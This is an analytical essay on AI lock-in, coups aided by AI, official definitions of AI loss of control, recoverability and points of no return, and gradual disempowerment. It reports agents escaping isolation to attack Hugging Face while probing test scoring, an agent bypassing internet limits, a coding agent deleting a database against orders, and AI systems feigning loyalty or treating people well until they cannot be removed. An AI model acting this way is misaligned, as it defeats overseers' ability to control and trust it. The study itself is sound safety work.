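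An extremely cautious institution could avoid most of these dangers by learning less. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could keep its systems away from troublesome arguments, stop all philosophy that might lead to drift, or halt technological progress entirely. If a dilemma seemed too dangerous to think through, it could choose a poor but not catastrophic option. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating.

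But control also requires the ability to overcome obstacles. An institution that stopped learning might preserve its goal perfectly but fail to achieve it, for example because it never developed the technology to leave a dying planet. Learning more makes the institution better at reaching its goal, but also creates more chances for the goal to change. Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible objection to the possibility of total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are less certain about alignment and drift prevention than about storage or defence against disruption.

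Anyone who fears permanent rule could use some of the same techniques to prevent it. Formation Research proposes adding random noise to AI systems, designing them to wear out, or making them restart regularly so that others can intervene. The noise would probably make them less competent at everything, and the restarts would fail against a system that could redesign itself. A restart can preserve a regime or interrupt it, depending on whether anyone else can act while the system is restarting.

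### Surviving disasters and rivals

Ord puts the risk of a natural catastrophe that kills everyone or ends civilisation for good at around 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, an institution would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to do much better, partly because biological diseases would not affect it. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

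Over longer periods, the institution would have to leave Earth, which will become uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years. It might then meet aliens at least as powerful as itself, although this is probably billions of years away, according to models cited by Finnveden and colleagues. Usable resources will eventually run out. A cosmic event such as a "Big Rip", in which expanding space tears matter apart, might also disrupt everything, but standard cosmology doesn't predict a Big Rip. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

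To deal with human rivals, an institution could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight powerful processors, which together may have matched the computing power of a human brain. Watching one person around the clock would therefore cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If it fell 100-fold, the total would be $7 trillion a year, which a world made much richer by AI could easily afford.

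Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary, because the institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring weapons that could threaten it and from escaping into parts of space it did not govern. They are least sure about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do more damage if everything depends on one centre.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects to MacAskill's version of the argument. He says that immortality doesn't enable anyone to take over the world, because immortals can compete with one another, and that it doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly, and software "consistently rots" even though it never dies. He thinks only "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, comes close to explaining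 how one power could impose its values everywhere, and he doubts it will happen.

Finnveden and colleagues would agree that immortality is not enough for indefinite control, which is why their institution also needs testing, resets and dominance. Software rots largely because the machines it runs on and the needs it serves change, even though the stored bits stay the same. A dominant institution could slow those changes. Hanson's doubts about foom are a reason to think dominance is unlikely, but they do not show that a dominant institution would lose its position.

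His point about competition is more damaging when nobody dominates. Groups whose values help them grow or fight could then displace others, however carefully those others had stored their goals. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI might weaken this effect, because systems with very different ultimate goals could be equally good at making money or winning wars. That may be true of a goal that concerns only the distant future, but a group that refuses to endanger civilians will still be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't care.

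Settling space would make even a dominant institution more vulnerable to competition, since its centre could not supervise colonies many light-years away. Finnveden and colleagues think each colony could carry an exact copy of the institution's goal, along with rules for resolving any differences. The methods for preventing drift would have to work separately in every colony, and a few colonies that drifted towards faster expansion might claim much more territory than the rest.

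### How seizing power could lead to keeping it

The argument assumes dominance without explaining how anyone would achieve it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first AGI project might become a world government in practice. If a private company ran the project, its AI systems might by default be loyal to the chief executive, who could then become an autocrat. They might instead be loyal to the company's system of governance, but the executive could collude with the board or start ignoring it.

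*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in a country. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow failed because it lacked that cooperation. AI systems could do the work of those people. The paper identifies three dangers. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves alone, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that would be hard to detect, and a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

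The AI systems that helped someone seize power could also help him keep it. Officers who help with one coup may later stage another, but AI soldiers loyal to one person would not try to replace him even ten years later. His chance of ruling for decades might then depend largely on whether he could seize power in the first place.

However, this ruler would depend completely on the loyalty of his AI systems. Replacing every human helper would remove the people who could betray him, but also those who could stop the AI systems if they betrayed him. If the systems only appeared loyal, his coup would have handed power to them.

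### Other ways to make power or values last

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill describes several further mechanisms, some of which do not need a single dominant power. They preserve different things.

Advanced AI could make a ruler effectively immortal. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Such a regime might last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. Finnveden and colleagues note that each copy may care more about its own happiness than the others', so a Politburo of copies might be unstable.

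People could preserve their values without force by designing new beings to share them. According to MacAskill, most future beings will probably be AI systems, and people will be able to choose what those systems want. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens he had designed to support him. Values could also persist without a dictator if each generation gave its moral views to the next. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas usually win because their opponents die. If moral progress works similarly, people who pass on their values perfectly might end it without meaning to.

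Two countries could also make a treaty and have AI systems enforce it. All the military and police systems in both countries would have to be loyal to the treaty, and each side would need to verify this by inspecting the other's systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that such a treaty could remain in force even after both sides came to regret it. By signing, the countries would exercise control over that part of the future but give up the ability to change it later.

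A balance of power might also become permanent if defence became much easier than attack. Castles and trench warfare once gave defenders this advantage, but each time attackers eventually found a way to overcome it. MacAskill thinks the advantage could last if it still held at technological maturity, when nobody would have anything left to invent.

### Whether anyone would do it

AI could strengthen people's ordinary reasons for wanting lasting power. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up technological and political change so much that leaders might see many upheavals in a single year. Leaders might then need a very stable regime just to stay in power, or even alive, for a normal lifetime. Once they had set up central enforcement and constant testing of AI systems, making the regime last a thousand times longer might take little extra effort. MacAskill adds that leaders who expected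 to live indefinitely would have much more to gain from holding on to power.

However, Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goal they could never change. With enough reflection, different people might also reach similar conclusions about what is good, which would make it matter less who had power first.

Fear of change may be another motive. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson argues that common reasons for expecting AI to be worthless and murderous would apply equally to any descendants changed by training or natural selection. He takes this as a sign that the reasons prove too much, but someone who found them convincing could conclude that human values should be kept from changing too. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson also warned that a central power strong enough to limit competition while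 humanity reflects on its values could itself end up freezing them.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. He presents this as his own view and does not derive it. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with a 50 per cent chance of each. Expected variance would fall by a third if there were a one in three chance that events this century settled the outcome, and they otherwise left the odds unchanged. It would fall by the same amount if events were certain to move the chance of an excellent future to either 79 per cent or 21 per cent. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a permanent regime.

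He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. These include a dictator's constitution, which someone would have chosen, and a scramble for star systems, whose result might be one that nobody chose.

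## Losses of control that can and cannot be reversed

An AI system could escape human control without becoming a permanent ruler. Engineers might unplug it the same afternoon, or a government might need ten years and most of the country's wealth to remove it. Official definitions differ on whether the first case counts as a loss of control, and some are unclear about the second.

### Official definitions

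The European Union's Code of Practice for companies that build general-purpose AI models defines loss of control as covering risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). This wording does not require the loss to last or to be hard to reverse.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts writes for governments, defines loss of control more strictly. In the 2025 edition, AI systems had to operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) kept the 2025 phrase.

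A scenario can count as a loss of control under one phrase but not the other. Suppose everyone knows that a month without electricity would stop a rogue AI system but kill millions of people. There is a clear path to regaining control, but it is extremely costly, so this is a loss of control by the 2026 report's definition and arguably not by the 2025 one. If programmers could instead stop the system by changing one line of code, but nobody knew which line, there would be no clear path, although regaining control would take little effort for anyone who knew how. The older phrase depends partly on what people know, while the newer one depends on what they would have to give up. Neither definition specifies how high a cost must be to count as extreme, or whether it matters who bears it.

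The definitions also differ on how people lose control. Bengio and colleagues focus on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. Casper and colleagues also include cases in which people passively cede control, as in gradual disempowerment.

Some other definitions don't mention reversal. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. The definition in a bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes systems that deviate from their operators' rules.

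| Definition | What people lose | Must it be hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | An AI system's compliance with instructions, rules or intended goals | No |
| Somani and colleagues | Adequate oversight of an autonomous, general-purpose AI | No, though the consequences may be catastrophic |
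| 2025 Safety Report | Anyone's control over one or more general-purpose AI systems | Yes, with no clear path back |
| 2026 Safety Report | The same | Yes, either extremely costly or impossible |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Human control over advanced AI systems | Yes, with no clear path back |

Engineers in other fields often use "loss of control" for something brief. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the car industry that a car has turned away from the path its driver intended. Pilots and drivers often recover from these. Chin and colleagues think that losses of control happen all the time, because no complex system operates without some of its parts failing.

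A permanent loss can also be harmless. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters and run their own copy. Casper and colleagues note that the risks of such models spread "internationally and irreversibly" after release. The developer can never regain the ability to modify or shut down every copy. On a literal reading of the EU's definition, people have permanently lost that ability, even if every user can direct their own copy and nobody is harmed.

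With a broad definition of loss of control, we can ask whether people have lost control and then, separately, how hard it would be to regain. A narrow definition settles part of the second question in advance, because it only counts losses that are hard to reverse. But narrow definitions are more practical for a government deciding when to declare an emergency, since people would soon stop taking the declarations seriously if it made one whenever a chatbot ignored an instruction.

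### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They looked for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could lead to a particular outcome, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

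They rated these 12 by severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), then proposed three categories.

- Deviation causes some harm but is easy to contain. The damage is below about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from an American government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here, including two pandemics and a war.
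- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. The other four scenarios, which all end in human extinction, belong here.

Stix and colleagues graph these scenarios by severity and persistence, but they use the same economic estimate for both, so every scenario has to lie on the diagonal. They acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, but argue that events that are harder to interrupt tend to do more economic damage, as longer blackouts and recessions do.

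More severe losses of control often last longer, but there are important exceptions. An AI system might start a missile exchange that killed a million people in an hour and then ended. Another might copy itself so widely that nobody could ever remove it, but only waste a little electricity. A single economic figure can't show both how severe a loss of control is and how long it lasts.

Persistence in this sense also differs from irreversibility. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. The missile exchange has low persistence because it soon stops, even though the deaths it causes are irreversible. For Strict loss of control, however, they also ask whether society could ever recover. The boundary between Bounded and Strict therefore depends both on whether the harm can be stopped and on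 whether it can be undone.

They leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, but their measure, economic loss, would also be poorly suited to it. If AI systems permanently took over every important decision and doubled everyone's income, the economic loss would be negative, and the event would rank as less severe than the deletion of a database. Yet Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as one of three existential outcomes, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, and note that it could coexist with material prosperity.

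In one real case, a coding system deleted a database after its user had told it not to change anything. Stix and colleagues classify this as a Deviation and argue that it isn't loss of control, partly because all 12 of their scenarios involve far more damage, with the least costly at about $30 billion. But few people write elaborate scenarios about deleted databases, so the absence of such cases from the literature is weak evidence about what the term means. A better argument is that the EU's Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the European market.

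### Stopping, repairing and regaining

"Regaining control" can mean stopping the AI system, repairing the damage it did, or regaining the power to decide what happens next. People can achieve one of these without the others. The database's owner could stop the coding system immediately and still lose the data if nobody had kept a copy. West Germans could choose their own government again in 1949, but nobody could undo the murders the Nazi regime had committed. People might also stop a rogue AI system and rebuild everything it destroyed, but still be unable to decide what happens next because the committee that directed the emergency response refuses to give up power.

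In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides stopping an incident into two steps. Containment halts the incident by cutting off what the AI system depends on, such as data centres, networks or electricity. Neutralisation then removes the threat so that people can safely turn these back on. If they do so before the threat is removed, the incident may resume.

Control is harder to regain when something is resisting. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems might interact too quickly for anyone to supervise them. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for such cases, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Disconnecting the systems from each other may be enough to end the problem. An adversarial system would adapt to whatever people did, so he recommends escalating deliberately and keeping each measure in place until someone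 has verified that the threat is gone.

The surest way to neutralise an adversarial system would be to leave some containment measures in place indefinitely or to replace the affected infrastructure. Gruetzemacher doubts that people would replace it unless the damage was close to existential. If they instead left the networks off permanently, they would stop the system but not restore the conditions that existed before.

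Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a civilisation can recover without reproducing today's institutions or technologies. For example, a country could lose control as a monarchy and regain it as a republic. Gruetzemacher thinks a recovery should preserve people's capacity to change their approach, so restoring the infrastructure while concentrating power would be inadequate. This fits the idea that control includes the ability to replace one's goals.

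Chin and colleagues add that people can recover only if systems exist to absorb failures, reset and rebuild at every level of goals that matters. For example, a bank might be able to restart its computers but still be unable to make its own lending decisions, because it has no staff left who know how to assess a loan without AI.

### Defining recoverability

Calling a loss of control "recoverable" says little without a deadline, a budget and a probability. Let *x* be the current situation, and let *K* be the set of situations in which people have control again. For a deadline *T* and a budget *B*, define

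*R*(*x*, *T*, *B*) is the highest probability of reaching *K* within *T*, at a cost of at most *B*, under any plan available to people.

A loss of control is recoverable by a given standard if *R* is at least the probability *p* that the standard requires. A longer deadline or a larger budget can raise *R* but never lower it. If regaining control is impossible, *R* is zero however much time and money people have. If it is extremely costly, *R* is low unless *B* is very large. Counting only plans that people could identify would capture the phrase "no clear path".

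This definition draws on viability theory, a branch of mathematics associated with Jean-Pierre Aubin that studies how to keep a changing system within acceptable limits. The theory distinguishes reaching an acceptable state from being able to remain in one. People who regain control for a day and then lose it have reached *K*, but not a part of *K* where they can stay. A demanding definition of recovery would require both reaching *K* and being able to stay there.

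*Topology of Sustainable Management of Dynamical Systems with Desirable States* (Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, 2016) further distinguishes desirable states that stay desirable even if everyone stops intervening from those that need continual management. It calls regions of the first kind "shelters". A world in which guards must watch a contained AI system forever might be acceptable, but it isn't a shelter. Sometimes people can reach a shelter only by passing through undesirable states, so they have to choose between uninterrupted comfort and eventual safety. For example, they might have to live without electricity for a month to reach a state where they no longer need the guards.

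Suppose an AI system that balances a country's electricity supply stops obeying its operators. They have three plans, which they will try in order of cost. The figures in this example are invented.

| Plan | Extra time | Extra cost | Chance of success if earlier plans fail | Chance of success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the software | 1 week | $1 billion | 40% | 40% |
| Disconnect and restart the grid, region by region | 5 weeks | $50 billion | 75% | 85% |
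| Replace the control equipment | 2 years | $500 billion | 90% | 98.5% |

The first two plans together take six weeks and cost $51 billion. Both fail in 0.6 × 0.25 = 15 per cent of cases, so the chance of success is 85 per cent. Whether this loss of control counts as recoverable depends on the standard, so two ministers who agree on every fact could still disagree about it. The loss is recoverable if the standard is an 80 per cent chance within two months for $60 billion, but not if it is a 95 per cent chance within a year for $100 billion, because the third plan is too slow and too expensive.

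The chance of regaining the power to decide may be lower than the chance of stopping the system. If the third plan requires an emergency council to govern for two years, there might be a one in five chance that the council then refuses to leave. The third plan succeeds in 13.5 per cent of cases, so the chance that it succeeds but the council stays in power is 2.7 per cent. People then have a 95.8 per cent chance of regaining the power to decide, compared with a 98.5 per cent chance of stopping the system.

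Each plan's chance of success depends on whether the earlier plans have failed, so the chances should not be combined as if they were independent. A system that defeats the first plan is probably more capable than it seemed, which makes the other plans less likely to work. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that the same institutions may be responsible for both prevention and recovery, so whatever disabled one could disable the other. If the second and third plans had only a 40 and a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones had failed, the overall chance of success would fall from 98.5 to 82 per cent.

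Preparation can improve the odds of regaining control. Gruetzemacher suggests that robots should need regular authorisation from people to keep working, and that power stations should have physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass. Measures like these could make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though with extreme losses. Recoverability depends on how a society has organised itself as well as on what the AI system can do. It can also fall while people wait, and the point of no return comes when it drops below the standard they have set for it.

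*R* also depends on how hard the AI system resists. One could calculate *R* from the system's expected behaviour, or assume that the system will resist as effectively as it can. The choice affects whether a temporary takeover counts as control over the long-run future. Suppose an AI system holds supreme power for a month before people remove it and undo everything it did. If they could have done this however hard it resisted, the system could never have made its power or its effects last, so it controlled only the present. If they succeeded only because it chose not to resist, then, like the ruler who could have stayed in power but went home, it did control the long-run future during that month, even though its rule left no trace.

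### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The agents had been taking part in a test of their cyber capabilities.

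METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and published its findings that August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

This was a loss of control by the EU's definition, since OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents. It is less clear whether OpenAI could shut them down. It presumably had the technical means, but it didn't discover that its agents were probably involved until a week after the attack ended. Control requires detecting a problem, deciding what to do and intervening. Here detection failed, so OpenAI didn't know during the attack that it had a reason to shut the agents down.

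The incident does not seem to meet the stricter definitions. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it had a clear path to containing the agents, and the known costs to the company were far from extreme. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. In Stix and colleagues' taxonomy, the attack would be a Deviation if the damage was less than $1.4 billion. It also resembles an example Gruetzemacher published two months earlier, in which an agent attacks outside systems from a data centre, and its developer shuts it down and makes later tests more secure. He put that example in his lowest class of incidents but warned that such incidents could still do significant damage.

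OpenAI also kept the power to decide what to do next, including whether to keep training similar systems. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work with its most capable models. It had regained control of the agents from July within days of identifying them, but it had not yet shown that it could reliably keep later ones within limits.

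### What an emergency response would cost

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Detection relies mostly on AI developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. An AI system may also behave differently in a test than in use. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. They recommend that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and hold regular exercises to test their escalation procedures. They also suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

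*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, considers a more extreme emergency, in which a rogue AI system has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. It examines three responses: deploying specialised AI against the system, shutting down the global internet, and setting off a nuclear explosion high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics.

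Using specialised AI against a rogue system might do the least damage, if it worked. One version would hunt down the rogue system, and another would compete with it for computing resources. Gruetzemacher cautions that the first version would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. People could then defeat one uncontrolled system and be left with another. Vermeer himself is unsure that the second version could compete successfully.

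Shutting down the internet would do more immediate harm. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend on it. People would also lose much of the communication they would need to organise a recovery. Vermeer considers a complete global shutdown particularly difficult, and a partial one might slow the rogue system without stopping its spread. People could reconnect the networks afterwards, but the threat might return if they hadn't neutralised it.

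An electromagnetic pulse would be the hardest to reverse. In 1962, an American nuclear test 400 km above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. A pulse strong enough to disable computers across a continent could also disable the power grid, and people would have to repair or replace the damaged equipment. Gruetzemacher classes this option with measures that shut down critical infrastructure. He thinks such measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, and that leaders should reserve them for when humanity is about to be disempowered.

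Leaders would also need to be very confident that the threat was real. Suppose a shutdown would kill 10 million people, and a rogue AI system would otherwise kill 5 billion. If the shutdown reduced the chance of this by 10 percentage points, it would save 500 million lives on average. But if there were only a 1 per cent chance that the rogue system existed, the shutdown would save an average of 5 million lives, half as many people as it would kill. Stockpiling food and protecting medical supplies could reduce the shutdown's death toll, which would make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

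One government could in principle carry out any of Vermeer's three options without the agreement of others. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants acted as senior American security officials and recommended a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Real officials might have to consider cutting off electricity or communications in countries that had no say. If that worked, people would have stopped the AI agents, but a foreign government would have made the most important decision of the crisis for those countries.

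## When a loss of control becomes irreversible

People bitten by a rabid animal usually feel well for several weeks. If doctors vaccinate them during that time, they almost always survive, but once symptoms appear almost nobody does. The infection becomes irreversible before the patient dies, and how long before depends on the treatment available. Until Louis Pasteur first used his vaccine in 1885, it was irreversible from the time of the bite.

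The point of no return for a loss of control is the time after which people can no longer realistically prevent or reverse it. This can come years before anyone holds supreme power, or years after someone has seized it.

### Before anyone takes power

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that anyone planning a career or a policy around AI should worry less about the day an AI system takes power than about the day it becomes too late to change course. He gives three examples of how it could become too late before any AI system holds power.

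In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a company has built a superhuman AI system and keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to align it. Competitors will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Those systems might need years to conquer the world, but Kokotajlo thinks the outcome would already be settled. In another scenario, weaker AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians won't slow them down, even though their capabilities are improving much faster than methods for keeping them safe. AI might also be good at little except persuasion, yet make public debate so tribal that governments can't take the risks seriously.

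Political obstacles are easier to reverse than the lack of any defence against a superhuman system. In February 2020, few governments would have considered closing every school in the country, but by April most had done it. A public's refusal to listen makes the loss of control irreversible only if AI systems move beyond human control before the public changes its mind.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that a misaligned AI system would win as soon as it neutralised its opposition, because delay would then favour it. To do this, it might only need to help persuade governments that a faulty safety method had worked, which many respected people would probably already believe. In 2020 he described the opposition as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who write blog posts. The opposition has grown since then. *Why do we need social singularity?*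 (Jedlička, 2026) lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and the 2023 dispute in which American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI.

Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could easily come before AI makes the world economy grow noticeably faster, since winning a political struggle may take less time than building factories. People watching economic statistics might therefore get no warning. He cites European conquest as a precedent. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not accelerate until the Industrial Revolution. He thinks it was already fairly clear by then which part of the world would dominate, and that other peoples could do little to change this.

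That date is questionable. In 1700 the Mughal Empire was close to its greatest extent, and the British in India held little more than trading posts. Most of the colonies also became independent later, although nobody could restore the American populations that war and disease had destroyed. So conquest may have passed a point of no return for those populations but not for European rule. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

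He also recognises that influence may decline over several years and may already be doing so. His definition concerns the influence of people trying to reduce AI risk. They could lose theirs while governments that had always ignored the risk kept the power to intervene. A date for the point of no return is therefore of little use without a statement of who can no longer act and what means they had.

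### After a seizure

Hitler's opponents inside Germany reached the point of no return about eighteen months after he took office, when they had almost no way left to remove him, but other countries could still defeat him and eventually did.

People might also be able to remove an AI system long after it seized power. If it took over every government's computers tomorrow, it would still depend on people to run power stations, mine metals and replace broken chips. They could bring it down by refusing to work, although many might die. The loss of control would become irreversible only when machines could do all this work without people. A system that understood its position might treat people well until then, so good treatment would be poor evidence that they could still remove it.

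A ruler who expects to reach this point has a strong reason to hurry, and opponents have the same reason to act early. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" describes the ruler's side of this race. The opponents' chances depend on how quickly their power shrinks compared with the effort they need.

### When the cost of reversal overtakes the capacity for it

A simple model illustrates the problem. All its figures are invented. People's capacity to reverse a loss of control starts at 100 and falls by 10 per cent a year, perhaps because they lose skills, money and allies. The cost of reversing it, in the same units, starts at 10 and grows by 20 per cent a year as more of society comes to depend on the AI systems. Reversal is possible as long as capacity exceeds cost. The two are equal when

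100 × 0.9^*t* = 10 × 1.2^*t*,

which gives *t* = ln 10 ÷ ln(1.2 ÷ 0.9), or about eight years.

| Year | Capacity to reverse | Cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 73 | 17 |
| 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 8 | 43 | 43 |
| 10 | 35 | 62 |

If reversal takes three years to organise, people must begin by year five. At that point they still have more than twice the capacity they need, so a minister could reasonably tell parliament that there is no emergency. If agreeing that there is a problem takes another two years, the debate must start by year three.

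The deadline depends heavily on the cost. If the cost starts at 20 instead of 10, the lines cross after 5.6 years, and people must begin organising before the end of year three. Halving the cost gains about 2.4 years, whenever engineers manage it. This is one reason to build physical shutdown controls before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

The model leaves out uncertainty, so recovery goes from certain to impossible at a single moment. It also assumes that people's capacity keeps falling while they watch the problem grow, an assumption that critics of gradual disempowerment dispute.

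### Choices that harden

The British writer David Collingridge described a similar difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded in society that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Later generations had to deal with smog and traffic in cities built around driving.

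In the crossing model, the dilemma is that acting is easiest in year zero, when people have the least reason to act. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, keep them that way, and watch for mistakes. However, people sometimes reverse a technology late. Manufacturers had been selling chlorofluorocarbons for more than fifty years when governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them because they were destroying the ozone layer. Production has since almost ceased. Relatively few companies made these chemicals, and they could develop substitutes.

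In a 1989 paper on competing technologies, the economist Brian Arthur explained one way that reversal can become harder. He considered buyers who arrive in random order and choose between two products, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each product becomes more attractive as more people use it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

Suppose that buyers choose between two products, A and B. A buyer's favourite is worth an extra 10 points to them, and each existing user of a product adds 1 point to its value. As long as neither product is far ahead, everyone buys their favourite. But once A has 11 more users than B, even people who prefer B will buy A, and its lead can only grow. On average, one product or the other captures the market after 121 buyers. Each is equally likely to win, and the order in which buyers arrive decides the winner.

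Nobody controls this outcome, though someone could have controlled it cheaply at the start by paying a few early buyers. The subsidy needed rises as A's lead grows. When A's lead is 11, a subsidy of just over 1 point will persuade someone who prefers B to buy B. When the lead is 1,011, the subsidy must be more than 1,001 points. Arthur's result requires that the advantage of having more users keep growing. If that advantage levels off early enough, both products can survive.

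The best-known supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David argued that it had become standard through a series of accidents in the early typewriter industry. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists could use them. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to it became fast enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

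Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy study and reported that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 test for the American government, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout gained no advantage over those who practised more on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis found no good evidence that the market had chosen an inferior keyboard.

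"The Fable of the Keys" convincingly criticizes the Navy study that favored the Dvorak keyboard, so QWERTY is a poor example of a mistake that people couldn't correct. The paper doesn't deny that QWERTY has lasted, but people may keep a standard because replacing it isn't worth the trouble. In that case, its survival doesn't show that the choice has become irreversible.

Railways are a clearer example of a costly standard, and also of its reversal. As Jedlička notes, the United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Many southern railways used a wider gauge until 1886, when workers moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days, after months of preparation. No single railway could afford to change its gauge alone, but the change became manageable when they all made it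 together. However, they were joining a larger network, and a group of railways would have found it much harder to leave it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control irreversibly without any AI system seizing power. People influence the economy, culture and the state directly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need people to function. AI could weaken both kinds of influence as it takes over people's work. It might also be more aggressive than people in pursuing what these systems reward, even when this harms people.

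Employers have to give some weight to workers' interests because they need their labour, and businesses make what people want because people can pay for it with their wages. If AI systems did most of the work, ordinary people would have less money and less bargaining power. A company that replaced its accountants with AI systems could hire some again a year later. After twenty years this would be harder, because few people might have trained as accountants and competitors that had kept their AI systems would have lower costs.

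Some evidence suggests that machines can shift income in this way. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found in 2014 that labour's share of global corporate income had fallen by about five percentage points since 1975, and attributed roughly half of the fall to cheaper equipment and software. But workers still received well over half of the income, and a smaller share is far from a loss of control over the economy.

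Culture has also depended on people to make it and choose which parts to pass on. Beliefs that ruin everyone who adopts them tend to run out of followers. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and discuss them with readers, so harmful ideas might spread more easily if they hold people's attention. Again, each step seems reversible, since anyone can ignore a chatbot's advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. Safety testers might correctly find before release that no single answer could do much harm, but miss the growing trust that makes later answers more dangerous.

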